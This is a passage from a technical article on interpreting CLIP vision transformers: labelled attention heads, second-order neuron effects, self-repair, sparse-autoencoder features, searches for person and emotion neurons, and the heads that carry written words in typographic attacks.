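The direct contributions of the MLP layers are therefore nearly constant, at least in the ways that matter for classification. The MLP layers may still matter indirectly, since later layers in this test still received their original output. The early attention layers also contribute little directly. Replacing the direct contributions of all but the last four attention layers hardly changed accuracy, but replacing those of the last four as well reduced it drastically.

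The attention terms split further into a contribution from each head and each token. Gandelsman and colleagues divided them by token and found that the contributions from the class token itself had a negligible effect on accuracy. The late heads mostly bring in information from the patches. This helps with reducing a neuron's 50 activations to one number, because it suggests that the activations at the patches matter more to the output than the one at the class token.

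### Labels for the attention heads

A head's direct contribution has the same length as a caption's vector, so one can compare the two. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to describe all 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14, with an algorithm called TextSpan. They started from 3,498 sentences, which they had ChatGPT write, and collected each head's contributions for many images. For each head, the algorithm then works as follows:

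1. It takes the dot product of every sentence's vector with the head's contribution for every image.
2. It picks the sentence whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. It removes that sentence's direction from the contributions and from the remaining sentences, then starts again.

The removal in step 3 keeps the algorithm from repeatedly picking the same idea. For some heads, the top sentences had an obvious theme, and the researchers named the head after it. Numbering in the table starts at 0, so layer 23 is the last.

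| Head | Label | Some of its top sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | Geo-locations | "Picture taken in Cyprus", "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colours | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |

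Descriptions of 60 sentences per head captured most of what the heads contribute to classification. When the researchers kept only the part of each head's contribution along its 60 sentence directions and replaced everything else in the output with its average, accuracy fell from 75.25% to 72.77%.

That test checks the sentences but not the labels, which people chose afterwards. A better check of the labels used Waterbirds, a set of images in which water birds and land birds are pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often gets a bird wrong if the background doesn't match. Averaging out the heads labelled as responding to location raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Averaging out ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five attempts. On ViT-H/14, averaging out the labelled heads helped much less, raising accuracy from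 37.2% to 43.3%.

Many heads had no clear theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some heads may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack the right sentences, or that several heads may only make sense together. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes SITH, a newer method that labels heads from their weights without images, but it also has to choose from a pool of concepts. Not every head is useful for every task. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025), removing a single head from a CLIP ViT-B improved its average recall in a retrieval test by up to 1.2%.

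A labelled attention head is quite different from a multimodal neuron. The geo-location head covers places from Arizona to Seoul, and it carries information computed in earlier layers. One has to follow a neuron's output through such heads to see what the neuron contributes.

### From a neuron to the output

Gandelsman and colleagues took this step in their 2024 study of OpenAI's ViT-B/32. They distinguish three effects that a neuron can have on the image's vector:

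- The **first-order effect** is what the neuron adds to the class token directly.
- The **second-order effect** is what later attention heads carry from the neuron to the class token.
- The **indirect effect** is the total change in the output when one replaces the neuron's activations by their averages and lets all the later layers recompute.

Ablating whole layers had shown that the first-order effects of MLP neurons are close to constant, so the researchers focused on their second-order effects.

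Its formula follows from what each part of the encoder does. Let p_i be the neuron's activation at token i. The neuron has a fixed output vector w, so it adds p_i w to that token's residual stream. A later head h gives token i an attention weight a_i^h, multiplies the token by a fixed matrix W_h and adds the result to the class token. W_h is called the head's value-output matrix. Once the attention weights are known, this step is linear, so the neuron's share of the head's output is

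Σ_i a_i^h p_i W_h w

Multiplying by the projection P and adding up all heads in all later layers gives the second-order effect:

φ = Σ_h (Σ_i a_i^h p_i) P W_h w

The bracket is a single number that depends on the image, while P W_h w is a vector that depends only on the encoder's weights. (The version that the researchers used also accounts for the layer normalizations, which mostly add constants.)

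In an invented example with two patches and one later head, a neuron has w = (1, 2). The head's matrix swaps the two numbers, giving (2, 1), and the projection then doubles the first, giving (4, 1). For simplicity, the head ignores the class token.

| Picture | Activation at patches 1 and 2 | Attention to patches 1 and 2 | Bracket | Second-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 4.5 | (18, 4.5) |
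| B | 5 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | (2, 0.5) |
| C | 2 and 2 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 2 | (8, 2) |

Pictures A and B activate the neuron equally, but its effect is nine times as large in A because the head attends to the right patch. Picture C would rank below B in a list of dataset examples, although the neuron affects the output four times as much in C as in B.

With a single head, every effect is a multiple of (4, 1). A real neuron usually has many heads after it, each with its own vector P W_h w. In ViT-B/32, a neuron in layer 9 (counting from 0) has two attention layers after it, with 24 heads in total. The direction of its effect could therefore vary a great deal with the attention weights, but whether it does has to be measured.

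### What the measurements show

Gandelsman and colleagues took one layer at a time, replaced the second-order effects of all 3,072 neurons in it with their averages, and measured ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, which lie just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Neurons in layer 11, the last layer, have no second-order effect because no attention layer follows them. In an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, the largest drop was smaller, and the effects were spread over more layers.

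Each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of the images. The evidence is that accuracy barely changed when a neuron's effect was averaged out on all images except those where it was largest. Accuracy dropped significantly when the effects were averaged out only on each neuron's 100 most affected images. With 3,072 neurons and 50,000 validation images, this second test removes about six neurons' effects from the average image.

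Oikarinen and Weng's finding that a channel's impact is spread over most images seems to contradict this, but both results may well be right because the studies used different networks and methods. Oikarinen and Weng ranked images by activation, set channels to zero and added up every change, however small. Gandelsman and colleagues ranked images by the size of the effect, kept the average effect in place and measured only accuracy. Many small effects can show up in a sum without changing which label comes first.

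To test whether a neuron pushes the output in one direction, the researchers took the images with its largest effects and computed the first principal component, the direction along which the effects vary most. They then approximated every effect as

φ ≈ x r + b

where r is that direction, x is a number that depends on the image and b is the neuron's average effect. Replacing all the effects in a layer by this approximation made a negligible difference to accuracy.

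The comparison with indirect effects used layer 9:

| Effect | Accuracy after mean ablation | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |

The second-order effects are much closer to one-dimensional than the indirect effects, but a single component still captures only about half of their variance. The rest may lie in directions that don't help distinguish ImageNet categories, or the errors of thousands of neurons may partly cancel out. The approximation might reduce performance more on a task that depends on finer distinctions.

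### Does the encoder compensate for missing neurons?

Azuma and Matsui measured about 62% ImageNet accuracy for the intact ViT-B/32, so ablating layer 9 lowers accuracy by roughly 32 points with the second-order method and 10 with the indirect one. The results differ because the second-order method changes the sum after the later layers have already processed the original activations, whereas the indirect method changes the activations themselves, and the later layers adjust. Fixing layer 9's neurons at their averages while the encoder runs would therefore lower accuracy by about 10 points.

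Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one. The idea comes from work on language models, where *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. Layer normalization can produce part of this effect. If a missing contribution makes the residual stream smaller, the next layer normalization enlarges everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this rescaling accounts for around 30% of an attention head's direct effect on average.

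"Repair" may be a misleading word. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing contributions are already present in the intact model. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the score for "dog" and a later component always subtracts 2 in response. Removing the neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 3. The later component is following the same rule as before, even though the smaller drop looks like repair. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) provides some evidence from a hybrid vision model. It compared block ablations with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the ablated block computed. The compensation in that model depended on the block's content, not only on the size of the disturbance.

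None of these studies looked at CLIP's transformers. In CLIP, the 23-point gap shows that later processing offsets much of the loss, but it doesn't show whether anything in the encoder reacts specifically to missing neurons.

Compensation by later layers is also different from the redundancy that Gandelsman and colleagues report among neurons that encode the same concept. Their ablations remove a whole layer at a time, so they can't show how much any one neuron matters. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) comes closer by finding groups of connected units for a concept. Ablating these groups in a CLIP transformer lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of random units. The experiment doesn't measure how much each unit in a group contributes.

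### Describing a neuron in words

Since a neuron's direction r has the same length as a caption's vector, Gandelsman and colleagues could write it as a weighted sum of text vectors:

r ≈ Σ γ_j t_j

where t_j is the vector of text j and nearly all the weights γ_j are zero. They found the weights by sparse coding. The algorithm picks the text that best matches the part of r it hasn't yet explained, recalculates the weights of all the texts chosen so far, and repeats. The pool contained either the 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 descriptions that ChatGPT wrote for ImageNet's categories. With 128 texts per neuron, the approximated directions gave nearly the original accuracy.

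For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the top four texts from each pool were:

| Common words | Image descriptions (shortened) |
|---|---|
| motorhome | A stretch limousine |
| yacht | A suit with pinstripes |
| cirrus | A caricature with a celebrity endorsing a brand |
| cabriolet | A Bullmastiff's prominent neck folds |

This neuron has its largest effects on images of cars and boats. Gandelsman and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic because one direction corresponds to several concepts, in this case limousines, yachts and cabriolets. Such overlaps predict some of CLIP's mistakes. When the researchers used them to design 100 pictures of dogs with other objects, CLIP classified an average of 22.7 as deer, compared with 0.3 when they used random neurons.

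The subjects of neuron 2914 are less clearly unrelated. Limousines, yachts, cabriolets, pinstripes and celebrities could all relate to wealth, and Goh and colleagues might have labelled a ResNet neuron with these associations "luxury". But the motorhome and the Bullmastiff fit that label poorly. One way to test this would be to render words such as "millionaire" and "caravan" as images and record the neuron's activations.

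The lists of texts are weak evidence of polysemanticity by themselves. The algorithm adds texts until it reaches the chosen number, 128, so even a neuron that responds to a single subject would get 128 texts, some with negative weights. That is a lot of texts for ViT-B/32, where the image's vector has only 512 numbers. The images are better evidence, especially when the top 50 include subjects that are missing from the first ten.

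The texts also cast some doubt on the claim that neurons are redundant. The researchers tried to describe individual images by combining the texts of the neurons with the largest effects on them, between 29 and 59 neurons per image in their examples. To their surprise, the top word for each image came from only one or two neurons. If many neurons encoded the same concept in the same way, the word would probably appear in more of their texts. Perhaps the neurons share a concept but the algorithm describes it with different words.

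### Compared with the ResNet's last layer

A layer-9 neuron in ViT-B/32 has two more attention layers and two more MLP layers after it, while a neuron in a ResNet's last layer has only the pooling layer between it and the image's vector. If a neuron in the ResNet's last layer is missing, no later neurons can compensate for it, though others in the same layer might encode the same subject.

In the last layer of RN50x16, a minority of the paths from neurons through pooling heads account for most of the model's accuracy. When Bu and Gandelsman kept only the most important 20% of these paths and averaged out the rest, accuracy fell by about 5 points. Some of the other paths may duplicate the important ones, and others may be irrelevant to ImageNet.

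One direction per neuron seems to be enough in the transformer but lowers the score by three or four points in the ResNets. The test was easier for the transformer, though Bu and Gandelsman present the result as a difference between the backbones. A ResNet's whole output passes through its last layer, so replacing the contributions of that layer's neurons changes everything in the image's vector that depends on the image. In the transformer, the researchers replaced only the second-order effects of one layer and left the rest of the vector unchanged.

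It would also be a mistake to conclude that the transformer's neurons are more polysemantic. In the 2021 census, people judged 18% of the sampled ResNet neurons to be polysemantic. Gandelsman and colleagues describe polysemantic behaviour as typical of the transformer's neurons but give no percentage. The studies differ in several other ways:

- **Layers:** The census covered the last layer, while the detailed examples from the transformer come from layer 9 of 0 to 11. The closest match in position would be layer 11, where the second-order effect is zero.
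- **Stimuli:** Goh and colleagues used images like those in CLIP's training data, rendered words and feature visualizations. The transformer study chose its examples from ImageNet, so mainly from photographs.
- **Criteria:** In the census, a person looked for a theme in whatever activated a neuron. In the transformer study, the images were those on which a neuron had the largest effect, and an algorithm chose the words.

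A neuron can look more or less specialized depending only on the images used to test it. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) examined the MLP neurons of a CLIP ViT-L/14 using pictures of simple shapes and found a subset that responded selectively to a single visual feature. Pictures of simple shapes can't show whether the same neurons also respond to other objects.

A fair comparison would draw random neurons from the ResNet's last layer and from layers 8 to 10 of the transformer, show both groups the same photographs, drawings and written words, and have people label the images without knowing which network they came from. The second-order effect could help choose transformer neurons that affect the output.

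### What the second-order effect leaves out

The formula treats the attention weights as fixed, but neurons can change them. A neuron's output becomes part of the queries and keys of later heads, so it can influence which patches a head attends to as well as the information the head takes from them. Gandelsman and colleagues left this for later work. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) shows that this influence on attention can matter. In an OpenCLIP transformer, some patches have unusually large vectors and attract attention for no visible reason. Intervening on a few "register neurons" removed these outliers from the attention maps. Such a neuron could redirect the attention of many heads and still have a small second-order effect.

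The formula also leaves out interactions between neurons. If a neuron in layer 5 activates one in layer 9, which then writes to the output through later heads, that path counts only towards the neuron in layer 9. Neurons can also suppress each other. In an example from Gandelsman and colleagues, a neuron for "dog" may stay inactive while another neuron writes towards "frog".

Both omissions make early neurons look less important than they may be, because their output passes through more layers before it reaches the class token. For example, the neuron for adjoining images that Ghiasi and colleagues found in layer 5 could strongly affect CLIP's answers by activating later neurons, even if its second-order effect is close to zero.

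## Have counterparts of the person and emotion neurons been found in CLIP vision transformers?

A brief literature search found no published study that identifies a single neuron for a named person or an emotion in a CLIP vision transformer. Such neurons may still exist, because the search also found hardly any attempts to look for them. The transformers seem to represent some famous people and facial expressions, but the evidence comes from the whole encoder or from directions that involve many units. Much recent work studies the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of neurons.

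These are the closest results:

| Subject | Encoder and layer | Test | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor Hugh Jackman | ViT-B/16, whole encoder | Generating a picture from his name | None |
| Blond hair | ViT-B/32, each layer | Switching off whatever responds to it | Groups of SAE features |
| Six facial expressions | ViT-B/32, best of 12 layers | Telling each one from a neutral face | A direction |
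| Morbidity | ViT-B, layer 10 | Feature visualization and ImageNet images | One MLP neuron |

### People

Goh and colleagues used photographs, caricatures, effigies and written slogans to identify the Trump neuron in CLIP's ResNets. The same pictures could be used to test a transformer, but the search found no such test for a real person or a fictional character such as Spider-Man. The best evidence that a transformer represents a particular person is the picture of Hugh Jackman that Kazemi and colleagues generated from his name, but that picture doesn't link him to any particular neuron.

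*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, but only their labels for gender and hair colour, so its features correspond to traits that many people share.

A method from *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* could be adapted to search the raw MLP neurons for ones that respond to particular people. The researchers made 500 pictures, each with one to five coloured shapes, and ranked the neurons by entropy, which measures how evenly a neuron's response is spread over the possibilities. With eight politicians instead of shapes, a neuron that responds to only one of them would have an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to all eight would have 3 bits. A counterpart of the Trump neuron would fall in between, since that neuron also responds weakly to Mike Pence. Showing that a neuron is multimodal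 would also require drawings and written names.

### Emotions

The most direct test of emotions is in an appendix to *Representation Engineering* (2023). The researchers used pictures of Mery, a stylized character who shows happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise, disgust or a neutral expression. For each emotion, they used 512 images to find a direction in the activations of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 that separates that emotion from the neutral expression, and tested it on 128 images. In the best of the 12 layers, accuracy was 74.2% for happiness, 73.4% for fear, 72.7% for anger, 68.8% for surprise, 61.7% for sadness and 60.9% for disgust.

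If half of the test images were neutral, guessing would give 50%, but choosing the best layer raises the score a little. If twelve people guessed independently on 128 images, the best score would average about 57%. The results for sadness and disgust are therefore weak if the researchers chose the layer using the test images, but those for happiness, fear and anger are clearly better than chance.

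This suggests that the encoder represents some expressions, at least on Mery's face. The direction for happiness may capture only the shape of this character's smile, and the test included no photographs of people or written words. A direction can also involve all 768 coordinates of a token, so finding one doesn't indicate that any single unit represents happiness.

Other researchers have used CLIP to build classifiers for facial expressions. *Knowledge-Enhanced Facial Expression Recognition with Emotional-to-Neutral Transformation* (2024) describes several. Some learn text prompts for an unchanged CLIP model, and others train the image encoder further, which can create responses that the original encoder didn't have. The classifiers are designed to recognize expressions rather than to find the units responsible.

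The raw neuron closest to an emotion neuron is the morbidity neuron that Ghiasi and colleagues found in layer 10, though it is unclear whether a grieving face would activate it. The search found no studies in vision transformers of moods such as boredom, which the ResNets represent by combining neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network, which they leave unchanged. For a list of activations x, such as the 768 numbers of a token in a ViT-B, a typical SAE computes

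f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + Σ f_j d_j

The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a much longer list of feature activations f_j. The second line rebuilds x as closely as possible by adding up directions d_j, each multiplied by its feature's activation. These directions make up the dictionary. Training sets the directions, the matrix W and the constants b and c.

The SAE should use only a few features at a time. One way to achieve this is to train it to minimize

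‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_j

where the first term is the error in rebuilding x, and the second is a penalty that grows with the total activation. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. A top-k SAE needs no penalty, because it keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across several neurons, provided that few of the concepts appear in the same picture. Each neuron then responds to several concepts, but a large dictionary can hold a separate entry for each concept.

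Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron A responds to Einstein and to grief, and neuron B responds to grief and to yachts. The dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for Einstein, (0.6, 0.8) for grief and (0, 1) for yachts. The encoder takes the dot product of the activations with each direction, and a top-k rule with k = 1 keeps only the largest result, shown in bold.

| Picture | Neuron A | Neuron B | Einstein | Grief | Yachts |
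|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 5 | 0 | **5** | 3 | 0 |
| A funeral | 3 | 4 | 3 | **5** | 4 |
| A yacht | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | **5** |

Neither neuron is a grief neuron, but the SAE has a grief feature. With an activation of 5, that feature rebuilds the funeral's activations exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The Einstein and yacht features could also produce (3, 4), with activations of 3 and 4, but those add up to 7 instead of 5, so the version with the penalty would also favour the grief feature.

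But a picture of Einstein on a yacht might produce activations of 3 and 4, and the SAE would wrongly represent it as grief. The method assumes that concepts rarely occur together, and a neat dictionary doesn't prove that assumption.

### Steering and suppressing features in ViT-B/32

Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of each layer of a CLIP ViT-B/32. Each SAE turns a token's 768 numbers into 49,152 feature activations. Some used a sparsity penalty, and others kept only the top 64, 128 or 256 features. The researchers trained general-purpose SAEs on ImageNet and others on the image collections they used in particular tests.

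The features were less sparse than in a language model. In the penalty version, an image patch typically activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 for a token in GPT-2. At 700, the SAE uses almost as many features to describe a patch as there are values in the patch's activation vector, which makes it harder to explain a picture by listing its features.

To find out which features can control the output, Joseph and colleagues set one feature at a time to a very high activation on all patches. They compared the model's zero-shot probabilities for 5,000 words before and after. The steerability score is, in effect,

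S = average over images of Σ_v (P̃_v − P_v)²

where P_v is the probability of word v before the change and P̃_v is its probability afterwards. A feature scores about 1 if it moves all the probability to one word, and about 1/n if it spreads it evenly over n words. The researchers counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.1, which corresponds to fewer than ten words.

In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features (11%) passed this threshold, and about 100, including a "dragon" feature, moved essentially all the probability to a single word. Typically 10% to 15% of features in the deeper layers passed, and the share was similar for what the researchers call the model's neurons.

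They also counted how many of the 5,000 words they could reach this way. They reached about 550 using a quarter of the last layer's features, and about 50 using a quarter of its neurons. These "neurons" appear to be the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, not the hidden units of an MLP layer. If so, the sample contained only 192 of them, which works out to roughly one word for every four coordinates, compared with one for every 22 features. The SAE would then give access to more words because it has far more units, and its individual units would be no better for reaching words than the coordinates.

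Steering shows what a feature does to the output, but not which pictures activate it. A feature that makes CLIP output "grief" might normally respond to black suits. The activations in this test were also unnaturally high.

For the suppression tests, Joseph and colleagues compared each feature's average activation on two sets of pictures, such as blond and non-blond celebrities. They set the features whose averages differed enough to zero and measured whether the model got better at classifying people by gender, a task in which hair colour is misleading. They did the same for the backgrounds in Waterbirds, the test with birds on mismatched backgrounds. The table shows the accuracy on the worst group, such as one combination of gender and hair colour, for the best layer.

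| Task | Nothing suppressed | SAE features, strict rule | SAE features, relaxed rule | Original coordinates, relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.8% | 81.1% | 86.7% | 80.6% |
| Waterbirds | 22.4% | 24.6% | 36.6% | 22.4% |

The strict rule chose the set of features that gave the best results for both the worst group and all pictures together. The relaxed rule allowed accuracy on the other groups to fall by up to four points. The CelebA percentages fit a group of 180 pictures, so the gains would be 6 and 16 pictures. These gains are still larger than those from suppressing the original coordinates. The pictures that activated the selected features most strongly showed blond people.

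This way of selecting features is poorly suited to finding features for individual people, because a feature for one blond actress would be active in too few of the pictures to raise the average much.

Joseph and colleagues used nearly the same procedure against typographic attacks. They compared the last layer's features on ImageNet pictures with and without added words, and also included features whose directions were similar to the ones they had found. This gave 495 features, or 1% of the dictionary. Setting these to zero lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy by only 0.7 points, and it helped with photographs of labelled objects:

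| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| SAE features suppressed | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

On its own, the method beats the Defense-Prefix only on the PAINT photographs, by one point, or about one picture out of 110, although the abstract claims state-of-the-art performance. Combining the two defences makes a clear difference only on the third set. The undefended model does much better in this study than in Azuma and Matsui's tests of OpenAI's ViT-B/32, so the two studies probably used different weights or captions.

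These results suggest that some features respond to writing in general. They provide little evidence about features that respond to both a thing and its name. If the added words are spread over a hundred categories, the word "shark" appears in only about 1% of the pictures, so a "shark" feature would need an enormous response to raise the average by the required amount. The extra step of including similar features may have added some features of this kind, but the researchers don't report looking for them.

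### Do people find the features easier to understand?

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a larger study of three transformers: a CLIP ViT-B/16, an ordinary image classifier and DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels or captions. The researchers used ImageNet to train top-k SAEs on the residual stream of each layer, and kept the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variation in the activations.

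They then had people rate the interpretability of features and raw neurons without knowing which was which. For each layer, they drew 640 units at random from both kinds. Raters saw the images and patches that activated a unit most strongly, and answered "yes" (1 point), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0) to whether it was interpretable. The raters were the researchers themselves and 16 students with no expertise in the field, and the students spent about two hours each.

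Both groups rated the features as significantly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer. Scores were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones, where many features represented things that are hard to name, such as the space between two objects. The study plots the average scores without giving numbers, and its description of the ratings doesn't specify which of the three transformers the units came from, so the size of the difference in CLIP is uncertain.

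A second comparison does give figures for CLIP. For each of 1,500 images, the researchers selected the units that seemed most important for the correct category and set every other unit to its median activation. The table shows how much of the category's score remained, averaged over different numbers of selected units.

| Network | Random neurons | Selected neurons | Random features | Selected features |
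|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 24.9% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 94.1% |
| DINOv2 | 24.7% | 42.8% | 27.5% | 85.1% |
| CLIP | 25.0% | 32.4% | 27.0% | 82.3% |

In CLIP, the selected neurons did only slightly better than random ones, while the selected features preserved most of the score. Part of the features' advantage may come from an extra "error" unit in each layer, which contains everything the SAE did not reconstruct and has no equivalent among the neurons.

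*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also reports that SAE units in a CLIP ViT-L respond to more consistent sets of images than the model's original units do. In this study, too, the original units appear to be coordinates of the residual stream. Given the argument from rotation, there is no reason to expect those coordinates to be interpretable, so they are a weak baseline. It would be fairer to compare SAE features with the hidden units of the MLP layers.

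The researchers labelled 200 features in each of 11 layers per network, or 2,200 for CLIP. Their categories include colours, shapes, textures, objects and "semantic" features, but none specifically for people or emotions. Their CLIP examples include one feature that responds to devices that show the time and another that responds to communication devices. A collection like this would be a good place to look for a happiness feature, although ImageNet is a poor source of named people, drawings and written words.

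### What automatic labels can show

Checking tens of thousands of neurons by hand would take a long time. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, developed a program that suggests a word for each neuron:

1. A CLIP model measures how well each image in a collection matches each word on a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The program records how strongly the neuron responds to each image, averaged over all positions.
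3. It picks the word that best matches the images to which the neuron responds most.

The score for a word t in the last step is

log Π_i [1 + q_i (p(t | x_i) − 1)] − log p(t)

Here p(t | x_i) is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word for image x_i. The weight q_i falls from 0.998 for the neuron's top image to 0.97 for its hundredth, and is zero for all other images. The last term lowers the score of words that would fit most neurons in the layer.

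Oikarinen and Weng tested this mainly on ResNet classifiers. The correct labels for a ResNet-50's output units are known, and the program got 95% of them right when it chose from the thousand ImageNet categories. In a separate evaluation, its descriptions were a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. Labelling five layers of the ResNet-50 took less than four minutes.

The program also works on vision transformers, so it could quickly search a CLIP transformer for candidates if the list included people's names and the collection included pictures of them. But a label of "Einstein" wouldn't show that a neuron is multimodal. CLIP matches the word "Einstein" with both photographs of him and pictures of his written name, so a neuron that responds to only one of these could still get that label.

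The program can label a unit correctly without pictures of its subject. Using a collection with no dogs, it gave the right breed for 46 of 118 output units that detect dog breeds. So if it labels a neuron with a person's name, the name could come from CLIP's associations with pictures of other things. The program also ignores responses outside the top hundred images, and Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that a single word can't describe a neuron that does different things at different levels of activation. Someone would still have to test each candidate neuron with photographs, drawings and writing.

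### Is a feature a substitute for a neuron?

One objection to using SAEs here is that they test something different from the 2021 work. Goh and colleagues found that CLIP's training had produced single neurons for people and emotions, although nothing in that training rewarded units that humans can understand. SAE features come from a second round of training that rewards directions that are active only occasionally, so it is less surprising when some of them are interpretable.

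The result also depends on the choice of SAE, since two people examining the same transformer may get different dictionaries even though its neurons are the same. The residual-replacement study acknowledges this problem and cites recent work showing that SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features.

One could reply that the neuron is only a convenient unit of analysis. Even in the ResNets, most of the people CLIP recognizes have no neuron of their own. A direction in activation space that responds to a person in photographs, drawings and writing would be just as informative as a neuron for finding out which concepts a transformer represents.

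This supports the claim that the model represents the concept, but it doesn't settle whether the concept has its own neuron. To check, one could compare the feature's direction with the vector that each MLP neuron adds to the residual stream. If one neuron's vector points the same way and the same pictures activate both the neuron and the feature, that neuron is probably the feature's main source. If no neuron matches, several units may produce the feature together.

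Another option is to train a transformer whose output consists of neurons. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) increased the length of a ViT-L/14's image vector from 768 to 55,296 numbers and put a ReLU after the final projection. These numbers therefore count as neurons, like the channels in a ResNet's last layer. A typical image activates roughly 365 of them (0.66%) in one version of the model and 260 (0.47%) in the other. The first version scored 77.1% on ImageNet, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary model, but did slightly better on average over six such tests.

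Qin and colleagues call these units multimodal in a different sense, meaning that the same unit is active for both images and captions. This is possible because the text encoder produces the same kind of vector as the image encoder. In ordinary CLIP models, SAEs trained on both image and caption vectors often have separate features for each, a problem that *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) calls a "split dictionary". A feature active only for images could still respond to photographs, drawings and pictures of a person's written name. A unit active for both photographs of Einstein and captions about him might not respond to a picture of the word "Einstein".

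The 2021 tests would be easy to run on the new model's 55,296 output units, since each unit gives one number per image. But its developers changed the training objective's output and trained on a different collection of 2.2 billion captioned images, so finding a happiness unit in the new model wouldn't show that OpenAI's transformers have one.

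## Which parts of a CLIP vision transformer read written words?

In CLIP's vision transformers, a small group of attention heads in the second half of the network carries much of the information about written words to the class token. When researchers switch these heads off, the encoder is much less likely to mistake an object for the thing named by a word written on it. This shows how a word reaches the output, but not whether the encoder represents the word together with the thing it names, as the multimodal neurons in the ResNets do.

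### Following a word to the class token

Only attention heads move information between tokens, so information about a written word must pass through at least one of them to reach the class token. Finding out which heads carry it, and how deep in the network they are, requires measurement.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied five OpenCLIP transformers, ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. They wrote the name of a wrong category at a random position on each image in ImageNet-100, a 100-category version of ImageNet. At each layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to name the object and one to name the written word.

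The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the first half of the network and then improved abruptly, exceeding 99% accuracy at the last layer in all five encoders. Within a layer, the attention step usually made both probes more accurate, while the MLP step tended to make them less accurate.

Hufe and colleagues suggest that the MLP layers compress or discard information. To check this, they counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the class token's activations. In ViT-B this number also tended to rise after attention and fall after the MLP, especially in layers 3 to 7, but the MLPs in layers 9 and 11 raised it. Lower probe accuracy doesn't prove that information is gone, because an MLP layer that combined the word with the object might also make the word harder for a linear probe to detect.

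The probes also don't show where the encoder combines letters into words, because they cover only the class token. The encoder could assemble the word at the patches in earlier layers, and the late heads might only move the result to the class token. Training the word probe on the patches that contain the writing would help test this.

### How Dyslexify selects heads

To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention goes to writing. If a_i is the attention that the class token gives to patch i, the head's score is

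T = average over images of (Σ_text a_i) / (Σ_all a_i)

where the upper sum covers the patches with text and the lower sum covers all patches. (The paper adds up the images instead of averaging them, which gives the same ranking.) The score leaves out the attention that the class token gives to itself. If a head puts 0.6 on the class token, 0.3 on the text and 0.1 on the rest of the picture, its score is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

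They added words at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs that had little text of their own, then calculated the score. They counted the two lowest rows of patches as the text area, so in a 14-by-14 grid, a head that attends evenly would score 0.14. Most heads in ViT-B showed no preference for this area. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe began to improve rapidly only after these heads.

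A head that always attends to the bottom of a picture would also score highly, so the score is only a starting point. The selection then works as follows:

1. Rank all heads by their score.
2. Starting from the top, switch off each head together with those already selected, and measure accuracy on pictures with and without false words.
3. Select the head if accuracy on the pictures with false words improves, and skip it otherwise.
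4. Stop when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall a full percentage point below the original, or after ten skipped heads in a row.

Switching off a head here means setting its contribution to the class token to zero. Its contributions to the patch tokens stay the same, so those tokens can still hold information about the word. Hufe and colleagues warn that the defence may therefore help less in systems such as LLaVA, which use the patch tokens.

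### What happens without these heads

The table gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-100. For the last column, a text detector found the false words and a program blurred them, with all heads left on.

| Encoder | Heads switched off | False words: before and after | Ordinary images: before and after | False words blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9%, 66.8% | 74.4%, 75.0% | 68.5% |
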